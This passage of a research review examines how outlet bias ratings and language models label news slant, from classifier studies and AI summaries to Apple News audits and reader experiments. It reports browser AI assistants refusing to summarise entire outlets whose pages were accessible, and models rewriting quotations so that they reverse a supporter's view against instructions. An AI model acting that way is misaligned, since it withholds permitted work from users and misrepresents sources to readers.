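The analysis also does not control for outlet. If Fox News is usually favourable to Trump and always labelled "right", sentiment and label will be correlated even if no one considered an article's tone when labelling it. Chatterjee acknowledges this and explains that controlling for the outlet would leave much less variation to work with. If the labels are copied from outlet ratings, almost no variation would remain, because nearly all articles from the same outlet would have the same label.

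The sentiment scores also came from a model, and nobody checked them against human readers' judgments. Llama 3.3 produced both the scores and one set of labels, so if it misjudges an article's tone, the same mistake can affect both and make them seem more closely related than they are. This may partly explain why the effects were usually largest with Llama's labels. It cannot explain why the effects with GPT-4o-mini's labels were also larger than those with the AllSides labels.

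The fine-tuned model provides the study's best evidence on whether models repeat bias. Its Trump effect of +0.045 is almost identical to the +0.043 in its training labels. The model learned the pattern in those labels, including any errors, so calling the result a correction assumes that the labels were right. The study reports no test on held-out outlets, so some of the gain in macro-F1 may come from recognizing outlets.

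One result looks more like a pattern that comes from the models themselves. For a group of tags about elections and campaigns, more positive sentiment moved the labels of both untrained models to the right, by 0.034 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.056 for Llama. The effects in the AllSides labels (+0.016) and the fine-tuned model's labels (+0.009) were too small to distinguish from zero. Chatterjee suggests that the untrained models used surface cues in election coverage that happen to be associated with one side.

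### The same article under nine outlet names

A swap test, which changes only the named source, avoids much of this uncertainty. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave language models the same article first with no publisher named and then under the name of each of nine outlets, three each from the left, centre and right of the AllSides chart. They used 4,500 articles from Baly and colleagues' corpus and the 1,273 hand-labelled articles from the SemEval competition.

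All six main models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, moved their ratings towards the named outlet's side. Invented names had a similar effect. When Park and Kim combined parts of real outlet names into new, right-sounding ones, the average rating from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved 0.445 to the right, on a scale where centre is 0 and right is 1. Left-sounding names moved it 0.280 to the left. The models had therefore learned what kind of name goes with each side, as well as the reputations of particular outlets.

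In the hand-labelled collection, an outlet's name changed the models' answers more often for articles that readers had not found hyperpartisan. Park and Kim suggest a model is less certain about an article with little slant and so relies more on the name. Names therefore have the most influence on neutral reports, which are also the articles that a partisan outlet's rating mislabels. The Associated Press's name barely changed the answers, and Park and Kim think the change in its rating from Center to Lean Left in 2022 may be too recent to appear much in the models' training text.

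These models reproduced outlet ratings without any training on weak labels. A model's agreement with outlet ratings is therefore poor evidence that it learned its political judgments from them, since it may have learned the same reputations from ordinary text. Versions further trained to follow instructions and human preferences also responded more strongly to names than versions without that training, which seems to have made the models depend more on reputation.

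### Training on partisan news

Other researchers have trained models on large collections of partisan news and then examined how the models behave. Two of the best-known projects use the same corpus.

For *POLITICS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 3.69 million articles on American politics that 11 outlets published between 2000 and 2021. They labelled each article with its outlet's political leaning, which they determined from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media ratings. Five outlets were labelled left, three centre and three right, and each outlet kept the same label throughout the period.

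The team used these labels to train RoBERTa with a triplet loss like Baly and colleagues', but applied it to reports of the same story. This trains the model to give reports from the same side similar vectors. A model could do this by recognising eight left and right outlets, so the team added a second objective that pushes apart two articles from the same outlet on different stories, which makes house style less useful. A third objective has the model fill in missing words, with names and emotional words hidden more often than others.

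The table shows macro-F1 on two of the eleven test tasks, chosen because their labels differ in kind.

| Model | AllSides articles | Hand-labelled SemEval articles |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without this training | 74.8 | 60.4 |
| POLITICS | 74.9 | 70.3 |
| POLITICS, trained to predict the outlet's side directly | 79.7 | 69.2 |

Weak labels raised the score by ten points on articles that people had read and judged, which agrees with the experiments in which a developer uses weak labels first and article labels afterwards. Training the model directly to predict the outlet's side raised the score by almost five points on the AllSides articles but lowered it by one point on the SemEval articles. This would be expected if direct training teaches a model more about outlets than about content. However, direct training also raised scores by one or two points on congressional speeches and YouTube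 comments, so the model did not learn only about outlets.

The team looked for political bias in the finished model by measuring how well it predicted the wording of 30,000 articles it had not trained on. Articles from centre and right outlets were easier to predict than those from left outlets, and the team suggests that Republican language has become more uniform. The test measures how familiar each side's wording is to the model, but a model can predict one side's wording well and still rate both sides fairly.

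Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used the same news collection for a more direct test. They divided it into left, centre and right using AllSides ratings, and made three similar collections from Reddit using lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. They then trained separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each collection. They used the ratings only to sort the articles, not as training labels. A neutral report from a left-rated outlet would therefore make the left collection slightly less left-leaning, but would not teach a model a wrong label.

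The team placed each model on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, by its responses to 62 statements. Left-leaning text generally moved models left and right-leaning text moved them right, usually by small amounts. Training on news changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average and its economic score by 0.90, while training on Reddit changed them by 1.60 and 0.61. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

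Feng and colleagues then trained the RoBERTa versions to detect misinformation and hate speech. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Extra text the model trained on | Misinformation | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% | 88.5% |
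| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% | 88.3% |

The overall differences are small, especially for hate speech, but they look larger when the results are broken down by the group targeted or the news source. The version trained on left-leaning news did better on hate speech against Black people (89.9%, compared with 88.8% for the version trained on right-leaning news), and the right-leaning one did better on hate speech against Christians (89.6%, compared with 87.8%). Left-leaning models were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning sources than from left-leaning ones, and right-leaning models did the reverse. The pattern has exceptions. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against men, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored lowest of the four on that group.

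Feng and colleagues worry that models amplify political bias, but their experiment shows that bias transfers from training text to models. To show amplification, they would have needed to score each news collection on the same scale as the models. For example, if a collection's writers would score −4 on the Political Compass and training on it moves a model by 0.6, the bias has been heavily diluted. Even this comparison would need care, because the models were first trained on different text and did not start at zero.

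Later work suggests that training after this stage matters too. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine language models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. Models trained to follow instructions showed consistent political bias in their articles, and also showed political bias when classifying articles. Base models, which have had only the initial training, wrote very differently. The instruction-following models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show which examples produced the bias, or whether the bias was stronger than in those examples.

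### Do summaries keep the source's slant?

News readers are more likely to see a model's summary of an article than its rating. As well as testing models as raters, *Left, Right, or Center?* tests their summaries of 1,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' corpus, balanced between left, centre and right. Nine models summarised each article four times in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. Summaries meant to be faithful counted as correct if Gemini's label matched the source article's AllSides label, and the others counted as correct if the label matched the instruction.

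| Model | Faithful | Left-leaning | Centrist | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Phi 4 mini | 40% | 17% | 91% | 10% |

Across all nine models, faithful summaries matched the source's label only 38% to 44% of the time. Most of this mismatch seems to have existed before the articles were summarised, since Gemini 3 Pro matched only 47% of the labels when it rated full articles in the same study. Its own faithful summaries matched about 44%, so summarising seems to have lowered agreement by only about three percentage points. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples of the corpus. A better test would have had Gemini label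 the 1,000 originals too and counted how often an article and its summary got different labels.

Every model in the table did better with left-leaning instructions than with right-leaning ones. The gap was 12 points for Grok 4 and 28 for GPT-5. The models may write weaker right-leaning text, or Gemini may be less likely to label a text "right" than "left". Because Gemini was the only judge, there is no way to tell which explanation is correct. The high scores for centrist summaries may also reflect Gemini's judging, since it was one of the models that answered "centre" too often when rating articles.

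Grok 4's results show that the limits are not built into the technology. The study suggests that xAI's looser safety training explains the difference, but does not test this.

### When the judge learned from outlet ratings

The measure of slant matters even more when a classifier trained on weak labels does the measuring. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a classifier built on the POLITICS model to label 500 articles from each of two collections, along with summaries of those articles by six systems. More than half of the summaries received a different label from the original article, and about a quarter moved to one of the partisan extremes.

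The same classifier also labelled the human-written summaries in two standard collections. One contains articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the other, XSum, pairs BBC reports with one-sentence summaries.

| Change from article to human summary | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | Two random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| One step, such as centre to left | 29% | 18% | 44% |
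| Two steps, from one side to the other | 28% | 43% | 22% |

The last column shows the results expected if labels were assigned to articles and summaries at random, with left, centre and right equally likely. In XSum, the classifier put a summary on the opposite side from its article almost twice as often as expected by chance. In nearly all of these cases, it labelled the article left and the summary right. The classifier was trained on full articles from 11 American outlets, and it is more likely to be unreliable on very short texts and on a British broadcaster than BBC journalists are to have reversed the politics of four reports in ten in a single sentence. The same unreliability could largely explain the changes in machine-written summaries.

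As a remedy, *P^3SUM* proposes a summariser that checks its draft against the classifier at each step and adjusts the wording whenever the draft's label differs from the article's. It kept the label in 54% to 55% of cases on three collections, compared with 49% to 54% for the best competing system. The same classifier steers the summariser and scores the result, so the gain shows closer agreement with the classifier, but not that readers would find the author's position better preserved. On one of the three collections, the correct answers were the POLITICS labels, which are outlet ratings.

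In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 models each combine several reports of one event into one summary. Every set of reports included outlets that AllSides rates left, centre and right. A BERT classifier trained on Baly and colleagues' corpus then labelled the political leaning of each sentence in the summaries. The models under-represented the centre and over-represented partisan content. Larger models were no fairer, and medium-sized ones often did best.

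This is the opposite of the centre-collapse in *Left, Right, or Center?*, where most wrongly labelled summaries came out as "centre". The two studies used different tasks and models, but they also judged slant differently. *Left, Right, or Center?* used a language model that answers "centre" too often, while Huang and colleagues used a classifier trained on articles labelled mostly by outlet and applied it to single sentences. They also compared the classifier's label for each summary with the outlet ratings of its sources. If the classifier tends to label sentences from neutral reports "left" or "right", summaries will look more partisan than their sources, even when they copy them word for word. Running the classifier on the source articles would have shown how much of the gap came from the classifier itself.

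*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids such classifiers. Models wrote neutral summaries of centre outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, and the researchers measured how similar each summary's text was to a left outlet's and a right outlet's report of the same event. The models differed significantly. Outlet ratings are more reliable here, as BASIL suggested, because the reports being compared cover the same event. But similarity also depends on length and on shared facts. A summary could be closer to the left outlet's report only because the centre outlet's report already was, so the study should have used the centre outlet's report as the baseline.

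### The browser audit

Xia and colleagues provide the best evidence on summaries that people actually see. They had GPT-5.2 score the slant of both the articles and the summaries that three browsers' AI features made of them, so they could compare each summary with its source article without relying on outlet ratings.

On average, the browsers reduced slant in their summaries of 28% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones. They summarized 95% of the 8,381 neutral articles neutrally. Each browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles on average and introduced slant into about 440, so the browsers mostly weakened bias rather than amplifying it.

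Some of this apparent reduction may come from scoring errors by GPT-5.2. If it wrongly scores an article as left, it will often score the summary as neutral, even if summarizing didn't change the slant. Scoring each article twice would show how much of the reduction comes from these errors.

Microsoft Edge reduced slant in 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the sides. Before summarising, there were 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. Among the articles whose slant Edge did not reduce, there were about 1.7. A reader who relied on Edge would therefore see a more left-leaning selection of partisan news than the publishers produced, even though each change moved an article towards neutrality.

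All three browsers also softened articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them (41% versus 23% on average). Xia and colleagues suggest that this may only reflect how writers express praise and criticism. Praise is often in the wording, which summaries tend to drop, while criticism may be in the events reported, such as an indictment, which an accurate summary has to keep.

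The audit's slant scores don't reflect the browsers' refusals to summarise some outlets, which matters for slant by selection. Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, even though the articles were accessible. Comet's message referred to the user's or organisation's settings. Whatever the reason, the refusals applied to whole outlets. The accuracy check has a similar limit, since it measures whether the article supports each sentence of a summary, but not which facts the summary leaves out.

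### Bias that models add

Researchers can test for a model's own lean without outlet ratings by changing one political detail in a text and keeping everything else the same. Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and compared the summaries. The summaries differed consistently, for example by giving Trump less emphasis than Biden in the same article. Since the text was otherwise identical, the article's slant cannot explain the difference. However, the swap creates some false or strange statements, and a summariser may play down a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned about the person.

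In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 topics, then choose the one they preferred without being told which was which. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, at rates from 52% to 76%. The preference might be political, or the models might write better Democratic articles. The result also doesn't show that a model will add slant to a report someone else wrote.

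*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) comes closest to testing whether models amplify bias. Yoo and Shin had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 topics from sets of statements for and against a position. They chose the mix of opinions, so they knew how balanced the input was. The articles leaned left even when the opinions were evenly split. When a model's preferred side was in the minority, its article gave that side more weight than the input did, but when that side was in the majority, the article followed the majority.

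This is a kind of amplification, but it depends on which side is ahead, so a single multiplier would not describe it. The models also altered quotations. In 33% to 38% of them, a supporter's statement was changed to express the opposite view, although the instructions forbade distortion. A reader could not detect this from the article alone, and a slant score might not reflect it either.

### The missing experiment

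None of these studies changes the error in outlet ratings by a known amount and measures the effect on a model trained on those ratings. Yoo and Shin varied the input but used no outlet ratings. Chatterjee compared a model before and after training on AllSides labels, but had no independent judgement of the articles. Feng and colleagues trained models on partisan text without measuring how partisan the text was.

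A direct test is feasible with existing methods:

1. Politically balanced panels read a random sample of articles, without the outlets' names, and label each one. The sample covers many outlets, and the researchers set some of these outlets aside for testing.
2. The researchers train copies of one model on the remaining outlets. One copy learns from the readers' labels and another from the outlet ratings. Further copies learn from the readers' labels with a known share of errors added, for example by marking 10%, 20% or 30% of the neutral reports from right-rated outlets as "right".
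3. Every copy, and the model before any training, labels the articles from the test outlets.
4. For each topic and side, the researchers compare the share of articles that a copy calls left or right with the share that the readers did.

The model's error will grow by about as much as the error the researchers added if it only repeats bias, and by more if it amplifies bias. Any remaining error in the copy trained on clean reader labels is either the model's own lean or ordinary inaccuracy, and comparing its left and right errors would help separate the two. The copy trained on real outlet ratings would show how much ordinary weak labels bias a model in practice.

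Paying readers is the main expense. BiasLab paid for judgements of 300 articles, and a test that covered several topics and perhaps 100 outlets would probably need thousands. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times from different random starting points, because a difference of a few points between two copies can arise by chance.

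## Products that label news by slant, and what they do to readers

Several companies show slant labels to readers or sell them to businesses. Most of these labels are outlet ratings, and a few are a language model's judgement of a single article. The companies publish little about how accurate either kind is. Outlet ratings make it easy to count how many articles a news app features from each side, and in 2026 a federal regulator cited such a count in a warning to Apple.

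### Ground News

Ground News is a website and app that groups reports of the same event and shows the political leanings of the outlets that covered it. According to *The Business of Balance* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), it collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and publishes about 30,000 AI-written summaries a day. It rates each outlet by averaging the outlet's ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check.

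For each event, Ground News shows a headline with no source, a few AI-written bullet points and a coloured bar called "bias distribution". Its top story on 3 September 2025 was Florida's decision to end vaccine mandates in schools. It listed 69 articles on the story, 55% from centre outlets, 37% from the left and 5% from the right.

Outlet ratings suit the bar, which shows whose outlets covered an event and not the slant of any one article. But readers also need to know how many outlets Ground News tracks on each side. If it tracks about seven times as many left-rated outlets as right-rated ones, a split of 37% left to 5% right is what equal interest from both sides would produce. If it tracks equal numbers, the same split means that right-rated outlets largely ignored the story. The same problem affects Blindspot, a Ground News feed of stories that one side covers much more than the other.

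The bar also describes the outlets, not the AI summary beside it. Yoo and Shin found that models wrote left-leaning articles even from evenly split opinions, so a reader who takes an even bar as a sign of a balanced summary could be misled. Nobody has published a comparable test of Ground News's summaries.

Harleen Kaur, co-founder and chief executive of Ground News, told CJR that it seemed unimaginable to have no simple way to assess the facts about current events. A regular reader said the site makes the partisan lines on an issue clear. The article is sceptical, noting that Ground News puts its ratings of outlets' factual accuracy behind a paywall, so most readers learn how coverage leans but not how reliable it is. It adds that how much a story differs from other coverage does not show whether it is true.

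AllSides said that Ground News uses its ratings without formal permission or payment, and Media Bias/Fact Check said it has no agreement with the company. Ad Fontes said that Ground News pays. Ground News declined to discuss its business relationships.

### Labels for single articles

AllSides launched its Bias Checker, which rates individual articles, in August 2024. The user submits a link, and the tool returns an estimated rating with examples of possibly biased text. It runs on GPT-4o, and AllSides (2024) said its ratings reflect the average judgement of all Americans. John Gable, the company's chief executive, presented it as a way to dissect media bias quickly and find a wide range of perspectives on an issue.

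AllSides' *Uncover Bias with Our New AI-Enhanced Bias Checker Tool* says the company "carefully calibrated" the tool to match its human reviewers. Neither announcement gives an agreement rate or the number of articles used for calibration. It is also unclear which human judgements AllSides used, because in 2024 its panels and surveys rated outlets. Since February 2026 its reviewers have scored individual headlines and articles in the editorial review survey. AllSides could run the Bias Checker on those articles and publish how often it agrees with the reviewers.

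On AllSides' *This is how tyranny works* (2026), a story page that links to a Guardian opinion column, the "Check for Bias" button sends the tool the column's web address, which contains the newspaper's name. If the name reaches the model, the rating may partly reflect The Guardian's reputation, as it did in Park and Kim's experiments. AllSides could withhold the name by sending only the text, although a model may still recognise the outlet's style.

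Calibration is also specific to each model. Dutta and colleagues found that different models placed the same television broadcasts closer to the centre or further from it, so AllSides would have to recalibrate its tool if it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model.

AllSides also sometimes uses AI to write the first draft of a news roundup, which editors then check, revise and label as AI-assisted (Gable and Brechter, 2025, *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI*). Gable and Brechter cite research indicating that AI leans left and increases bias in people as one reason to keep a politically mixed group of editors in charge. No editor reviews the Bias Checker's output before readers see it.

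Ad Fontes Media is more cautious with the public, since its Media Bias Chart uses only scores from human panels. Its model's scores go to business customers, such as advertisers deciding which news to support. It is also the only one of these companies with a published error figure, an average gap of about four points between model and human scores. That gap is small on a scale from −42 to +42, but the Associated Press scores only −2.24 overall. The model can therefore separate strongly partisan articles from ordinary ones much more reliably than it can rank ordinary news reports by slant.

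In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began adding an AI panel called Insights to its opinion pieces. The panel places each piece on a left–right scale, summarises its argument and lists opposing views. Columns are easier to label than news reports because the writer usually takes a side openly. Within days, the newspaper removed the panel from a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California, after critics said that the AI-generated opposing views played down the Klan's racism. Even when the label is correct, the text generated to balance an article can be misleading.

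### Counting what an app shows

In an aggregator audit, researchers list the stories an app displays and look up the rating of each story's outlet. Nobody has to read the articles, so the method takes little work and is easy to repeat.

For *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025*, Weinzierl and Mastrine of AllSides recorded two sections of Apple News at 10 a.m. Eastern Time every day from 6 to 19 October 2025. Apple's editors choose the stories in both sections, and readers' personal settings do not change them. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has run a longer count using the same AllSides ratings. NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March* (2026) says the center's researchers record the top 20 stories at about 8:30 each morning. *60 to 1* (Moon and Morris, 2026) gives the totals for 12 months. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Apple News* reports a smaller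 count based on that organisation's own ratings.

| Count of Apple News | Stories | Left | Centre | Right | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, 2023 | 252 | 53% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| AllSides, October 2025 | 166 | 50% | 23% | 2% | 24% |
| Media Research Center, 12 months | 6,849 | 71% | 28% | 1% | Left out |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 100 | 68% | 20% | 12% | – |

Much of the difference between AllSides and the Media Research Center comes from the unrated outlets. Without them, the October 2025 audit would have found 66% of stories on the left and 3% on the right. Ashcraft notes in *How Apple News Shows Its Bias* that the unrated stories in 2023 came mostly from apolitical sources, such as architecture and cooking magazines. Dropping them raises the left's share without changing the political news on display.

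The "60 to 1" headline ratio is also fragile. Apple News showed 4,832 stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones. Google News showed 4,283 and 239, a ratio of 18 to 1. Left-leaning outlets' share of rated stories was nearly the same in both, at 71% and 68%, so almost all of the gap between the two ratios comes from the small number of right-leaning stories. Moon and Morris name The Telegraph among the right-leaning outlets, although AllSides' chart of November 2026 lists it as Center. Moving 20 stories out of the right-leaning group would change the ratio from 60 to 1 to 79 to 1.

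Semafor's *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* criticizes the Media Research Center for counting The Wall Street Journal as centrist despite its right-leaning opinion content. In January 2026 the Center found 440 left-leaning stories out of 620 on Apple News, and none from the right. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that 54 of the 620 came from the Journal. Counting those as right-leaning would raise the right's share from zero to 9%, but left-leaning stories would still outnumber right-leaning ones by about eight to one.

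The choice of rater also seems to matter, since Media Bias/Fact Check put the right's share at 12%, though it counted different stories, probably at a different time. The site said the mix could reflect an algorithm or the leanings of mainstream media, and that it was not accusing Apple of deliberate bias.

### What the counts miss

AllSides deliberately ignored what the articles said, so that its reviewers' opinions of them could not affect the result. The 2025 audit therefore counted stories from left-rated outlets whatever their subject. Apple's Top Stories section carried 36 of them from 6 to 16 October and, judging by their headlines, at least 11 had little to do with partisan politics. These included a hurricane off Mexico (CBS News), the Nobel Prize in physics (NBC News), the rescue of hikers on Mount Everest (The Independent) and a tribute to the actor Diane Keaton (Variety). An audit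 of political slant should probably leave out such stories, including those from centre outlets.

Even the political stories may be neutral individually, as most of The New York Times's news reports were in Budak and colleagues' study, but form a slanted selection. The same October list includes a Politico report on racist messages among young Republican leaders, and counting outlets cannot show whether the app gave comparable Democratic embarrassments the same prominence. An auditor would need a list of events to check that, as in Puglisi and Snyder's study of scandals.

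A count of featured stories also needs a baseline of the stories that editors could have chosen. AppleInsider's *FTC uses selective Apple News study* points out that the Media Research Center looked for articles from Breitbart and The Gateway, which do not publish on Apple News. But the New York Post and the Daily Mail do publish there, so this explains only part of the gap. A fairer study would compare the mix of outlet ratings among each morning's featured stories with the mix among all articles available on Apple News that morning.

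Some other objections are weaker. Semafor says the app's content varies by user, but Apple's editors choose the same Top Stories for everyone. Android Authority criticises the count for covering only lists of 20 stories at set times in the morning, which was a reasonable worry when there was only one month of data. There is now a full year of counts, and AllSides ran separate audits in 2023 and 2025, so an unusual month is unlikely to explain the imbalance. However, all the recent counts took place in the morning.

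Audits can find a lean in either direction. AllSides reported that White House Wire, a page of news links run by the Trump administration, took 57% of its content from right-leaning outlets, while Yahoo News took 53% from left-leaning ones. AllSides rated its own roundups at 36% left, 30% centre and 34% right. Its *News Curation Principles* says that editors use the company's ratings to choose an even amount of content from each side, so the audit mainly confirms that they followed this rule.

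Researchers can count the outlets that an AI search tool cites, as the earlier audit of Google's search results did for ordinary links. But a citation in an AI answer is less informative than a link, because the answer may take one figure from a left-rated outlet and most of its account from a centre one, yet each counts as one citation. An answer can also cite both sides and still leave out one side's main point. A good audit would therefore also record how much of the answer each source supports and compare the answer with its sources. It would have to check which outlets the tool refuses to use as well, since the browser assistants that Xia and colleagues tested declined to summarise Breitbart and ZeroHedge.

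### From a count to a regulator's letter

In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about the Media Research Center's findings. Ferguson said that the agency is not the "speech police", according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), but that it can act against companies that mislead consumers. The FTC notice describes three ways in which promoting or suppressing news for its perceived viewpoint might break the law:

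- The practice contradicts the company's terms of service.
- Consumers would reasonably expect something else, so that failing to disclose the favouritism is a material omission.
- The practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

An outlet count is weak evidence for any of these. The FTC's theory is about choosing stories because of their viewpoint, while a count shows only the result of the choices. Weinzierl and Mastrine say they did not examine in their audit whether any bias is intentional. Apple's promises also matter. It says its editors vet stories for quality and accuracy, which is different from promising political balance. David Bozell, the Media Research Center's president, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that the app nevertheless presents itself as a neutral news platform. In the same article, David Inserra of the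 Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the allegations would be irrelevant even if true, because the First Amendment protects Apple's choice of stories.

Politicians have drawn conclusions that the data don't support. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) cited the January count as showing that Apple had "systematically suppressed" right-leaning publications. Suppression implies that editors passed over suitable stories because of their politics, which nobody has tested. AllSides's ratings became evidence in this dispute, but Fox Business reported that the company had no part in the study and did not know its findings in advance.

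*Considering the Federal Trade Commission's Double Standard on Media Bias* (Napoli, 2026) argues that the agency uses one organisation's bias research to justify an inquiry while investigating other organisations for theirs. NewsGuard, which rates news sites' credibility, has disputed Ferguson's view that it favours the left, pointing out in a filing to the FTC that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos (NewsGuard, 2026). These pairs are too few to rule out bias, though a gap in average scores between left- and right-leaning outlets would not prove it either, since the outlets may differ in reliability.

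The dispute continues. Cornelio (2026), in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*, reports that Bozell sent the FTC a letter on 30 November asking for a further investigation, and based the request on the 12-month count.

### Do labels help readers notice bias?

Two experiments tested how labels affect people's judgement. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of label with no label among 214 Americans recruited online. One of the six showed the outlet's AllSides rating on a five-point scale.

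Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with the label assigned to their group. To test whether people had learned a skill from the labels that they could apply to new text, the team then showed them six statements about abortion without labels and asked them to click on the biased words. The table gives F1 scores for how well their clicks matched the words that three researchers had already marked as biased.

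| Label shown in the first part | F1 in the second part |
|---|---|
| Gauge of biased wording, marked low, medium or high | 0.526 |
| Biased words highlighted in the text | 0.510 |
| Shields for trustworthiness | 0.488 |
| Balance of positive and negative sentiment | 0.474 |
| Outlet's AllSides rating | 0.446 |
| Plain bar for the share of biased words | 0.430 |
| None | 0.427 |

Only the gauge and the highlights raised F1 significantly, by about 0.07 each after adjustment for participants' backgrounds and the statements' content. Participants found 25% of the biased words with no label, 38% after using the gauge and 37% after seeing highlights. Highlights also made people better at telling biased words from unbiased ones. The gauge did not clearly do so, and may just have encouraged people to mark more words.

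The outlet rating had no significant effect, which is not surprising because it doesn't identify loaded words. The test covered only wording, and an outlet rating might help more with noticing a one-sided choice of stories. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It is still a poor result for the kind of label that products show most often.

Half of the score behind the trustworthiness shields came from how far the outlet's AllSides rating was from the centre, so a partisan outlet lost shields even if its reporting was accurate. Participants who saw the shields reported the lowest trust in the statements and were the least willing to share them, so combining slant and trustworthiness in one icon may affect how people treat accurate news.

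Readers' own politics mattered more than any label. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own views. This supports a criticism by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the founder of FactCheck.org, who told CJR that people who ask for unbiased news mean "news I don't recognize as biased".

### Do AI labels make readers too confident?

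Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues studied how a language model's judgement affected 124 American crowd workers. Each person read three news snippets about one event, one each from a left, centre and right outlet, without seeing who had published them. The participants classified each snippet and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and answered again. The explanation was one sentence for half the participants and three bullet points for the other half.

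| | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI label matched the publisher's rating | 47% | 52% |
| Reader agreed with the AI before seeing its label | 63% | 59% |
| Reader agreed with the AI afterwards | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence before | 5.48 | 5.11 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 5.85 | 5.60 |

People became more confident in their answers after seeing GPT-4o's label, whether or not it matched the publisher's rating. Most of the mismatches were probably GPT-4o's mistakes, because the two researchers who labelled the same 60 snippets had mostly agreed with the publishers' ratings.

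The odds that a reader would change an answer were about three times as high with the detailed explanation as with the brief one. Tripling the odds less than triples the probability. If 10% of answers changed with a brief explanation, for example, 25% would change with a detailed one. Agreement with the AI rose by 16 points in the detailed group and 5 points in the brief group. Final agreement was higher in the detailed group, but the difference was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence that detailed explanations influenced readers more comes mainly from the changed answers.

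Wang and colleagues note that they generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and that GPT-4o's label differed between them for 8 of the 60 snippets. The detailed group also began with lower confidence, so it may have been easier to persuade. Reading a snippet a second time might also make people more confident, and the study had no group that answered twice without AI to show how much of the rise came from the label. Rereading is a less likely explanation for the switching, because the two groups differed mainly in how much the AI explained.

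These results suggest that it is risky to rely on explanations in place of accurate ratings. The AllSides Bias Checker returns an analysis with each rating, so a careful reader can check its reasoning, but other readers may find a wrong rating more convincing because it comes with reasons. AllSides could reduce this risk by showing how often the tool's ratings match people's, especially for articles near the centre.

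### Does seeing the other side's stories change minds?

According to CJR, Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, surveyed more than 1,200 Ground News subscribers in 2024, before and after they read four stories from the Blindspot feed. Three of the stories did not change readers' views. The fourth, about the Biden administration limiting the entry of Cuban refugees, made Republican subscribers more supportive of open refugee policies. Bram concluded that highlighting stories covered mainly by one side can reduce polarisation in certain contexts.

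One success in four is modest support for that conclusion. If none of the stories had any effect, and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

or nearly one in five. Separate tests for Republicans and Democrats would raise it further. The refugee result is plausible all the same, because the story gave Republicans an unfamiliar reason to sympathise with refugees, many of whom were fleeing a communist government.

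Ground News subscribers are also unusual because they chose a service that promises to show them every side. People who avoid opposing views might react differently, or never open the feed. The study tested the effect of reading particular stories, so it offers little evidence about the slant labels themselves. The benefit Bram found came from showing people news their usual outlets had not covered, which a product could do without labeling any article as left- or right-leaning.
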